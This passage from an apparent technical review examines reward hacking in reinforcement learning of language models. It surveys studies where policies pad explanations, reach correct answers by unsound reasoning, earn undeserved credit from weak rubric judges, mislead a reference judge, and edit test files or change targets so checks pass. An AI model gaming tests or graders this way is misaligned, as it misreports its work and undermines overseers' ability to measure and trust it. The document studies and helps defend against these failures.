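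An attribute at its minimum isn't always a disaster. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, harm is guaranteed to grow without limit only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. In a half-life report, the policy can at worst leave out the uncertainty or make it up, so the loss has a limit. They also prove that the harm disappears if the optimizer must hold the omitted attributes constant. Many training runs penalize the policy for drifting away from the original model. This is a crude version of that remedy because the penalty resists good changes as well as bad ones.

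### When an unscored quality improves anyway

For language models, the weakest assumption is that scored and unscored qualities compete. Stating an uncertainty takes a few tokens out of thousands, and careful analysis makes a correct number more likely. GRPO tends to reinforce an unscored quality when answers that have it receive higher rewards than the rest of their group, and to suppress it when they receive lower ones.

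The half-life answers show all the possibilities. With the checker alone, A and B have advantages of +1, and C and D have advantages of −1. Adding up the advantages of the answers that share a quality gives a rough idea of which way the update pushes that quality.

| Unscored quality | Answers that have it | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Background subtracted | A, B, C | +1 |
| Uncertainty stated | B, C | 0 |
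| Conclusion stays within the data | C, D | −2 |

Nothing scores background subtraction, but the update makes it more common because D got the wrong half-life by skipping it. The update has little effect on stating an uncertainty. It makes restrained conclusions rarer, but only because both wrong answers happened to have them. Over many groups, such coincidences should average out unless answers with restrained conclusions really are wrong more often.

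The multitask argument therefore fails when the unscored part of an answer helps the scored part, and also when it doesn't detract from the scored part. In the second case, training creates no pressure to remove or preserve the unscored quality.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding only the final answer usually favors correct reasoning too. Its theory implies this for the training problems but doesn't guarantee that the benefit carries over to others. The study tested this with a stricter measure of success that also covers the reasoning, which a language model checked several times for each answer.

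If the policy can get the answer another way, such as by recalling the isotope's half-life, its reward no longer depends on its reasoning. It can then get the background subtraction wrong and still earn the checker's reward.

### Padding the reasons

Researchers usually can't tell whether an unscored quality has declined, because they can't measure it exactly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can measure it. The policy reads an AI agent's request, such as one to send an email, together with the decision to allow or block it and the rules behind that decision. It then explains the decision in two to four sentences. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination, which can combine in 124,416 ways. A program can check every combination to find out which features determined the decision.

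Suppose the rules block a request because an intern is sending data to a public website. The role and the destination together guarantee that decision whatever the other eight features are, but neither is enough alone. An explanation that cites only these two features gets full marks. The true score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation cites), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Citing all ten features would give a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and a score of 0.33.

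Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with different rewards and measured the true score throughout. The score started at 0.731, and training directly on it raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

One alternative rewarded only the decision. In 137 of the 150 steps, every rollout in the group earned the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those steps. The true score ended at 0.714, a decline well within the margin of error. The unscored reasons didn't clearly get worse, but they didn't improve as they did under the exact reward. The result is weaker evidence about harder tasks, because the prompt here already contained the decision and the policy only had to repeat it.

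Another reward scored whether the cited features were sufficient to guarantee the decision. A sufficient set stays sufficient when irrelevant features are added, so this reward can't detect padding. On unseen rules, the reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. A second run ended with a true score of 0.639. One explanation late in training cited eight features, only three of which mattered. It received a perfect 1.00 from the sufficiency reward, but its true score was 0.55.

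This resembles the multitask argument, but limited effort explains little of the drop in precision. The explanations got slightly shorter during training, from 65 words to 57 in the first run. Precision fell because citing more features made sufficiency easier to achieve, so the two would have conflicted even with unlimited space.

### Auditing a grader before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also tried to predict this damage before training. Their measure, selection error, is how often a grader scores the worse of two answers higher, counting only pairs that differ in true quality. A tie counts as half an error, so a grader that can't distinguish the answers gets 0.5.

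For example, suppose the true order of the half-life answers is B, A, C, D. The checker ties A with B and C with D but ranks the other four pairs correctly, so its selection error is 1/6. The judge wrongly ranks C above A and B, so its selection error is 2/6. Adding their scores with equal weights ranks all four answers correctly, so the combined selection error is 0.

The audit doesn't require a policy. For each of 60 requests, a program writes explanations whose citations are known exactly. Some are faithful, some are incomplete and some are padded, while others cite only irrelevant features, give no reasons or state the wrong decision. The grader scores them all, and the program compares the grader's rankings with the true ones. The audit also records whether the grader scores too high or too low on average.

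The table compares the audit with the results of training. Where there are two values, they come from two runs.

| Reward | Selection error | Average over- or underscoring | Steps without a signal | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
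| Recall without precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| True score with 15% noise | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Language model finds the citations | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |
| One rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Related features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |

For each feature, the noisy version had a 15% chance of misreading whether the explanation cited it. The four graders with a selection error of 0.19 or more left the policy below its starting score, while those at 0.09 or less did about as well as the true score or slightly worse. So a grader can give inaccurate scores and still be a good reward if it ranks the answers correctly.

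Selection error is an imperfect predictor because it counts both ties and wrong rankings as errors, although they affect training differently. A wrong ranking reinforces the worse answer, while a group of tied answers causes no update. The decision-only reward had by far the highest selection error but did less damage than sufficiency, because most of its errors were ties. Arunkumar and colleagues correct for this by multiplying selection error by the share of steps with a signal, which a short trial run can measure.

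After this correction, they estimate that graders that score too high do 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error as graders that score too low. The difference is smaller in the uncorrected figures. Sufficiency and 15% noise had similar selection errors, and both left the policy about 0.2 below the average for the true score. The better evidence comes from a replication with different training software, in which sufficiency lowered the policy's score by 0.08 to 0.09 and the same noise lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.02.

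The replication supports using the audit to predict what kind of failure will occur, but not how bad it will be. The sufficiency reward did some damage in all ten new runs, clearly so in seven. The damage ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and tests of adapter size and numerical precision didn't explain the difference. For the first set of new runs, the original formula predicted damage of 0.31 for the sufficiency reward and 0.39 for the decision-only reward, but the observed values were 0.08 and 0.03.

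Every trained policy had about 4 billion parameters, and almost all the evidence comes from one kind of task with artificial rules. Arunkumar and colleagues also trained on 14 sets of real access rules, but these were so easy to explain that none of the rewards did measurable damage. When the policy that had learned to pad was tested on real rules without further training, it still cited nearly everything, yet it got the highest average score of any version. Most of the differences in that test were within the margin of error, but the result shows that a combined score can hide padding even when it includes precision. The result for the language model is also limited to identifying which features an explanation cited, since a program still calculated the score.

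No program measures the true quality of an analysis in the half-life task, but a developer could still audit the task's graders with pairs of answers that differ by one planted fault. For example, the developer could delete the background subtraction from a good answer's code and keep the reported half-life, which creates a worse answer that the checker gives the same score. The audit would cover only the faults the developer thought to plant.

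### Right answers by unsound routes

In mathematics, reasoning is the part of an answer that most often goes unscored. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a reward for only the final answer. Four annotators reviewed four answers to each of 170 problems and sorted the correct answers with unsound reasoning into six types.

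| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Canceling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the right answer after confused work that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
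| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when only the absolute value matters | 15 |

Miracle steps suggest that the model could already produce the answer before it finished the derivation. To test this, Mang and colleagues checked the model's 64 most likely answers when it had to respond without any reasoning. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of unsound reasoning. The researchers consider memorization from the original training data a likely cause but acknowledge that the evidence is indirect. A reward for the final answer reinforces recalling an answer as strongly as deriving it.

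The proposed remedy, the Rubric Reward Model, is a small judge model that scores the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point rubric for each training problem and used it to score sample solutions, and the small model learned to reproduce these scores. The rubrics require explicit links between steps but accept any valid method, whereas fixed checkpoints can penalize alternative routes.

Mang and colleagues then trained two policies from the same base model, one with the final-answer reward and one with the rubric score instead. They measured Verified Pass@1024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a correct answer and sound reasoning, according to Gemini. On AIME 2024, it was 26.7% with the final-answer reward and 62.6% with the rubric.

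Part of this gain comes from solving more problems, since the rate without the requirement for sound reasoning also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%. Among the problems solved, the share with at least one sound solution rose from 46% to 75%. Because the policy gets so many attempts, the measure counts problems it solves only occasionally, so it doesn't indicate how far a user can trust a single answer.

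The rubric score isn't a hybrid reward, because no program checks the final answer. Mang and colleagues also tried a mixed reward that was three quarters rubric score and one quarter final-answer check, but they report only the length of its answers during training. The experiment is therefore good evidence for scoring the reasoning, but it doesn't show whether adding a final-answer check to the judge's score helps.

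### Did the errors disappear or move?

In the two policies' correct answers, miracle steps fell from 175 with the final-answer reward to 50 with the rubric, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Outcome irrelevance, an error that doesn't affect the answer, rose from 67 to 118.

Mang and colleagues regard this rise as a side effect of more detailed reasoning. The policy trained on the rubric writes longer solutions and often checks its work, so it has more chances to make harmless slips. In one example, a point goes through the same series of reflections and shifts six times. The rubric-trained policy correctly proved that every second repetition returns the point to its starting position, then miscalculated one coordinate while checking the result. The other policy made a clearly worse mistake, misunderstanding how to reverse the process, and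 got the right answer by luck.

Another explanation is that the errors moved into steps that the answer doesn't depend on. A rubric that requires a derivation rewards text that looks like one, so a policy that used to give a recalled answer without deriving it might now add faulty steps. These errors are harmless only if nobody uses the intermediate results. In the pendulum solution with the wrong mass, for example, the angle was right but the kinetic energy was 200 times too small.

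Mang and colleagues' counting method makes it hard to choose between these explanations. They excluded answers that got full marks from Gemini, reasoning that a rubric reward can't correct an error the rubric doesn't catch. But this leaves out the errors that nothing scored. If training on the rubric produced more answers with full marks, the counts could fall even if the reasoning was no sounder.

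The human review that Mang and colleagues used to test Gemini's reliability is less favorable to the rubric. Annotators found unsound reasoning in 152 of 403 correct answers (38%) from the policy trained on final answers and 153 of 457 (33%) from the one trained on the rubric, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rubric produced more sound solutions, 304 compared with 251, but the number of unsound ones hardly changed. Combined with the shift in error types, this suggests that new errors replaced some of the old ones. The review can't confirm this because it doesn't break down the annotators' results for the second policy by error type.

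Gemini was also too strict. The annotators judged 93 of the 388 answers it flagged in this review to be sound. The error counts are therefore likely to be too high for both policies, but Gemini was about equally strict with each, so this probably doesn't bias the comparison.

### Old errors, new errors and displaced errors

An unscored error in a trained model may have existed before training, become more common because of training, or replaced another error after the developer added a check. These cases call for different remedies, and identifying each one requires a different comparison.

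Counting errors during training can't show which ones the model already made before reinforcement learning, so the base model has to be checked too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* found by manual inspection that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning.

In *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images generated about 230,000 answers during training. Of these, 20,600 (8.9%) had the right final answer but flawed reasoning. They made up about 15% of all the right answers. In one case, the model reached the correct count of four horses in a picture by overlooking one and inventing another. Human reviewers confirmed the flaws in 95.8% of a sample of 1,000.

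Old errors still do harm if the reward reinforces them. Lu and colleagues reduced this by showing the judge a full reference solution. The judge then caught 82% of flawed answers, compared with 50% when it saw only the final answer. This comparison favors the full solution, because the same judge had already rejected the test answers when it saw that solution. The effect on the policy is more convincing, with an average on eight benchmarks of 66.7 when the judge saw full solutions and 64.7 when it saw only final answers.

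Showing that training increased an error requires measuring the same model before and after training, preferably alongside a model trained with a better reward. Arunkumar and colleagues did both. Under the sufficiency reward, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. Under the true score, it fell from 5.3 to 3.9 and from 4.0 to 3.8. This is the clearest evidence that an incomplete reward can make an unscored quality worse, though only for a quality that conflicts directly with the rewarded one.

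The evidence for displaced errors is weaker. Mang and colleagues compared two trained policies without counting the base model's errors, so the final-answer reward may have increased miracle steps or left them unchanged. They also replaced the final-answer check instead of adding to it. A better test would train two policies from the same model, one with the checker alone and one with the checker and a judge, and count every type of error in both, including errors in answers that got full marks. It would also report errors per step, since longer solutions have more chances for error.

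## Which component do policies learn to exploit?

Policies learn to exploit both the programmatic checks and the model judge. In ordinary training, they find answers that the judge scores too highly, and the same exploit often works on many prompts. They exploit the checks mainly when they can alter the test or when the test measures something easier than the task. Most experiments train against one component at a time, so they show how each one fails but not which fails first in a hybrid reward.

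### Training against a weak judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how policies exploit a judge. The researchers, from Scale AI, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), with no programmatic checks in the reward. Three reference judges from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect training.

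The study's main measure, the exploitation rate, shows how much of a policy's newly earned credit is undeserved. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts and listed the criteria that the training judge credited this time but not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, weighted by points, that all three reference judges reject.

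| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

Some of this is ordinary error. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 82.9% of medical criteria, and the paper lists 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These three figures add up to 100%, so the last two are shares of all verdicts, not false-positive and false-negative rates. On a sample of medical prompts, the untrained policy met about 29% of the rubric by weight. If that share applies here, the weak judge accepted about 15% of unmet criteria and rejected about 23% of met ones. Because most criteria were unmet, about 31% of the credit it gave before training would have been wrong. The exploitation rate started not far above that, at 39%, so the evidence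 of exploitation is the rise to 65%.

The exploitation rate can rise even when the judge makes no more mistakes than before. If 60 of 100 new credits are deserved at first and only 20 of 60 are deserved later, the rate goes from 40% to 67%, but the judge makes 40 mistakes each time. The rewards suggest that more than this happened. The weak judge's reward kept rising after the reference judges' reward had leveled off, which means that undeserved credits were accumulating.

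The policy still learned something useful from the weak judge. In medicine, the reference judges' reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and ended at 27.7%. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small policies. But Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once.

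### Three kinds of undeserved credit

The judge gave undeserved credit 53,447 times across the four runs. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples here apply these types to the half-life task.

- Partial satisfaction (36.0%): the criterion requires several things and the judge accepts some of them. If one criterion asked for an uncertainty and its source, an answer might earn the points by giving only the uncertainty.
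- Implicit content treated as explicit (34.6%): the judge fills in something the answer never states. It might assume that an answer explains where the uncertainty comes from because the answer mentions counting statistics.
- Imprecise matching (29.4%): the answer is about the right topic but doesn't make the required claim. A remark that detectors pick up background radiation might earn the points for subtracting it.

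The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policies probably wrote more of the kinds of answer that the judges already wrongly credited, rather than discovering new exploits.

### A rubric that leaves things out

A judge misapplies a rubric when it credits an answer for a criterion the answer doesn't meet. A rubric is incomplete when one answer can meet more of the criteria than another and still be worse.

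Mahmoud and colleagues tested for incompleteness by comparing the medical policy before and after training with the strong judge. The three reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. Their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what got worse.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
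|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% by weight, while the share of penalty criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The half-life rubric also favors inclusion, with 8 of its 10 points for including something and 2 for restraint.

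The judges without rubrics weren't neutral either. Their instructions named the five qualities in the table, and the scale for factual correctness depended on the number of errors. If 5% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains one error and one with 60 contains three, so the longer answer gets a lower rating even though it is equally reliable. The drop in factual correctness may therefore be partly another effect of length, although a reader would still have more false statements to deal with.

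The runs also give a rough idea of how much of the loss comes from judge mistakes and how much from incomplete rubrics. As graded by GPT-5.4, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. If the strong judge had made no mistakes, incomplete rubrics would account for 42% of the weak-judge loss in medicine and 19% in science. The strong judge did make mistakes, so the rubrics' real share is probably smaller.

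### A warning that needs no second judge

Three reference judges are expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each test question.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers when it sees the rubric, and again when it sees only the question.
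3. Subtract the first figure from the second and average over all the answers.

The result is normally negative. If the averages are −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.4. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write the kind of answer it would write with the rubric, even when it can't see it. Those answers make a good target, because even the untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the reference judges when it could read the rubric. Training without the rubric in view never got it past 0.38.

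Within each run, the gap's correlation with the reference judges' reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing at about the time the reference reward peaked, while nothing in the training reward indicated a problem. Stopping early wouldn't have helped much in the medical runs, though. Across the three policy sizes, choosing the version with the highest training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points of reference reward, compared with at most 0.13 points when the version was chosen using the gap.

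This signal can reveal that a rubric is being misapplied, but not that it is incomplete. If a rubric encourages long answers with more false claims, a policy that learns to satisfy the rubric will close the gap while its answers get worse.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many overlapping biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has found. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by planting a known bias. Its test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against its rubric, and the other adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The policy receives only the total, but the researchers can see both parts.

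They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two datasets, HealthBench and a set of instruction-following tasks called VerInstruct, with four planted biases each. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which exploitation began and an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. An odds ratio above 1 means that good answers had the feature more often than poor ones. The last column gives a detection agent's estimate.

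| Dataset | Feature with a bonus | Start of exploitation | Odds ratio | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Set format | 301 | 0.86 | 383 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 482 |

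Within each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature that bias rewarded tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unbiased part of the reward was already reinforcing such features. But there were only six runs, and how common a feature was at the start could also matter. The researchers suspect that the two biases the policy never exploited rewarded features too rare for it to find.

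Exploitation reduced the benefit of training but didn't always erase it. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8% before training and 47.4% after training without a planted bias. It scored 44.4% after training with a bonus for certain words and 36.1% with a bonus for self-praise. In the VerInstruct runs, all three exploited biases left the model worse at following instructions than before training. However, the bonuses were large. Each equaled the rubric score of 0.5 that an answer had to exceed to count as successful.

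The detection agent read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early answers with late ones to find a feature that had become common, then narrowed down when the change began. Its estimates were off by 120 steps in total, 82 of them in one run where the change was gradual. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. The comparison covered only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

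### When the reference judge is fooled too

Mahmoud and colleagues' method assumes that the reference judges resist whatever fools the training judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where this assumption fails. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges scored immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

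Policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The training reward approached its maximum while the reference judge's scores fell, and a larger judge only delayed this. With 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose along with the training reward. But when the researchers read about 100 answers from one of these policies, they found it had learned to write text that misled the judge instead of doing the task. The same policy scored 89.6% for creative writing on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where another model, GPT-4.1, was the judge. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against such answers didn't help.

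For two of the judges, agreement with the reference judge did not predict how well policies trained against them would do with it. A 14-billion-parameter judge that had rubrics but didn't reason reached an agreement of 89.7, where 100 is perfect, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 89.3. Policies trained against the reasoning judge did well with the reference judge, but those trained against the larger judge did badly.

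GPT-OSS-120B is also the strong training judge whose exploitation rate showed no upward trend in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. Their runs ended before step 500, whereas the misleading answers in Liu and colleagues' study increased sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. The two studies gave the model different grading instructions, so rubrics might have made it harder to fool, but the stable exploitation rate is weak evidence about longer training. Three reference judges from different companies are harder to fool together than one, but they could still share a weakness. Plesner and colleagues also acknowledge this limitation, although they argue that cheap judges are good enough for training.

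### Checkers that policies have beaten

A policy may be able to change what a program tests, even though it can't persuade the program. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment to measure this. The policy must combine a given set of numbers arithmetically to reach a target, and it can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. The training reward depends mainly on whether the test passes. A separate program, which the policy can't edit, checks whether the arithmetic is correct.

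Two of the eight models that trained directly on this reward learned to cheat. One, with 3 billion parameters, changed the target to a number it could reach on about 60% of problems. The other six improved at the actual task.

The researchers then trained those six models on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only examples that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, passed by cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of the six models learned to cheat on most problems, one of them on 96% in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) also used *Countdown-Code*, with cheating in 10% of the demonstrations, and a policy rewarded on the test result alone quickly learned to cheat too.

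In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), policies exploited the programmatic checker without altering it. The task was to find a logical rule that explains a set of labeled examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether the answer labeled each example correctly, so an answer could pass by listing the labels instead of giving a rule. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Training with this checker produced the shortcut, and training with a stricter one eliminated it.

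Even an error-free checker can reward the wrong thing. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) trained a small model to find the smallest set of features that explains a decision, using a program that measured every property exactly. The first version of the reward gave more weight to including relevant features than to leaving out irrelevant ones. Within 25 steps, the share of answers with exactly the right set fell from 58% to 33%, while the reward rose by 0.012. Like the medical rubrics, this reward favored inclusion too much, but it used no judge.

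### A weak test that did little harm

Policies don't exploit every flaw. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks from a public dataset. One version of the reward used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 automatically generated ones. Zhang ran each version with five random seeds for 400 steps and fixed the main predictions in advance.

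The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. About half of the solutions that passed them but failed the stricter tests were actually wrong. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.2 points higher than the one trained with the original tests, and the analysis makes a difference above 0.75 points unlikely. The share of rewarded mistakes didn't grow, even when training ran twice as long. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching new ones.

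A likely reason is that each wrong program passed the tests for only one task. Exploiting a missing edge case in one set of tests doesn't help on the next task, whereas editing the test file or writing what a lenient judge likes can work on every task. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so a stronger policy might still learn to recognize which tests are weak.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

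Training can reinforce a flawed answer only if the policy writes one and the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two conditions in a measure called exposure:

exposure = N · p · FPR,

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that contain the flaw, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 0.3% of answers and succeeds 90% of the time earns about 0.7 undeserved rewards per step. One that appears in 4% and succeeds 40% of the time earns about 4.1, so the policy should exploit it first.

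The researchers tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges that compared mathematics answers with a reference. The flaws were 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answers that some judges accept. The policy wrote only 19 of these in 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted examples in its fine-tuning data. It exploited a flaw in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only 6 was it the one the judge accepted most often. In the three runs without planted examples, the policy did not exploit any flaw within 300 steps.

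All 12 cases came from hard prompts. An accepted fake gets a larger advantage when its group contains few correct answers, and here the advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy prompts. This is a concern for difficult scientific tasks, where the judge's score alone often determines the update.

Exposure also helps explain the other results. A few cheating examples in *Countdown-Code* made cheating common enough for training to reinforce, and the two unexploited biases in CHERRL may have rewarded features that the policy almost never produced. Exposure also explains why a more accurate judge can be exploited more often. Of two related judges in Lyu and colleagues' study, the more accurate one led to exploitation in all three runs on hard prompts, while the other did so in only one run, because the more accurate judge accepted more of the planted answers.

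### Is the judge always the weak point?

There is some reason to think policies learn to exploit judges. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies had exploited them, and Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey arguing that a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. Judges' mistakes also tend to apply across criteria. An answer that only hints at the required content can earn undeserved credit on almost any of them.

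But a compiler only checks that code compiles, and several of the exploited rewards above came from programs. In the RLR3 audit, adversarial answers beat criteria checked by programs more often than criteria judged by a model, though a language model had extracted the values that the programs checked.

The exact-reward experiment on explanations is a counterexample. Policies exploited two hand-written programs, but using a language model in the same role did no measurable harm. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected policies to exploit the model because it initially scored their explanations too high. But the model only identified the cited features, a program penalized padding, and the model's mistakes rarely changed which of two explanations ranked higher. The result comes from a single run. A judge that has to decide whether an interpretation is sound also has far more room for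 error.

Published results may also exaggerate how easily policies exploit either component. Researchers who study reward hacking choose conditions that produce it, and many deliberately plant the flaw to be exploited. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. In *Countdown-Code*, both models that learned to cheat without examples were Qwen models, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted even after seeing examples.

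For a hybrid reward, the size of each undeserved reward matters as well as its frequency. Suppose that checker and judge have equal weights and that a training step produces 256 answers to tasks like the half-life one. In 5% of them, the policy falsely claims to have subtracted the background, and the judge accepts the claim 80% of the time. That makes about 10 undeserved rewards of 0.2 each, or 2.0 in total. In another 2%, the policy's analysis fails and it reports a half-life from memory, which the checker always accepts. That makes about 5 undeserved rewards of 0.5 each, or 2.6 in total. The checker's flaw produces more undeserved reward even though it is exploited less often. A hard gate would increase that reward further, because the remembered number would also unlock the judge's points.

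## How well does each component agree with experts?

The comparison of the two flaws above assumed that the judge accepts 80% of false claims about the background and that the checker accepts every half-life reported from memory. To find the real rates, a developer has to compare each component's verdicts with those of experts. The better judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. This agreement doesn't guarantee a good reward, because the rubric may omit what experts care about and a policy could learn the judge's remaining errors.

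### Measuring the parts separately

Experts label each criterion in a sample of answers as met or unmet, without seeing what the checker or the judge decided. The developer then compares each component's decisions with the experts' labels, using only the criteria that component scores. False positives and false negatives should be counted separately, because a policy can learn to exploit false positives, while false negatives mostly slow its training.

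A grader's overall agreement with experts can look high even when one of its components is unreliable. Suppose experts review 100 half-life answers and label each of the six parts that were divided earlier between the program and the judge.

| Part of the answer | Who scores it | Verdicts that match the experts |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | Program | 100 |
| Half-life within 2% | Program | 98 |
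| Uncertainty stated | Program | 97 |
| Conclusion stays within the data | Judge | 96 |
| Source of the uncertainty explained | Judge | 95 |
| Background subtracted | Judge | 54 |

The grader agrees with the experts on 540 of 600 verdicts, or 90%. But on background subtraction, which is worth 4 of the rubric's 10 points, the judge does little better than chance.

| | Judge: subtracted | Judge: not subtracted |
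|---|---|---|
| Experts: subtracted | 42 | 8 |
| Experts: not subtracted | 38 | 12 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders kept their usual share of positive verdicts but gave them at random. The experts find a subtraction in 50% of answers and the judge in 80%, so pₑ is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. With pₒ at 0.54, kappa is 0.08. Perfect agreement would give 1 and chance would give 0.

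Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, so a judge can't score well just by getting the common verdict right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here F1 is 0.65 for "subtracted" and 0.34 for "not subtracted", and macro-F1 is 0.49.

Neither measure shows the direction of the errors. This judge accepts 76% of the answers that didn't subtract the background and rejects 16% of those that did. A judge with those two rates swapped would have the same kappa and the same macro-F1, but a policy could exploit it much less.

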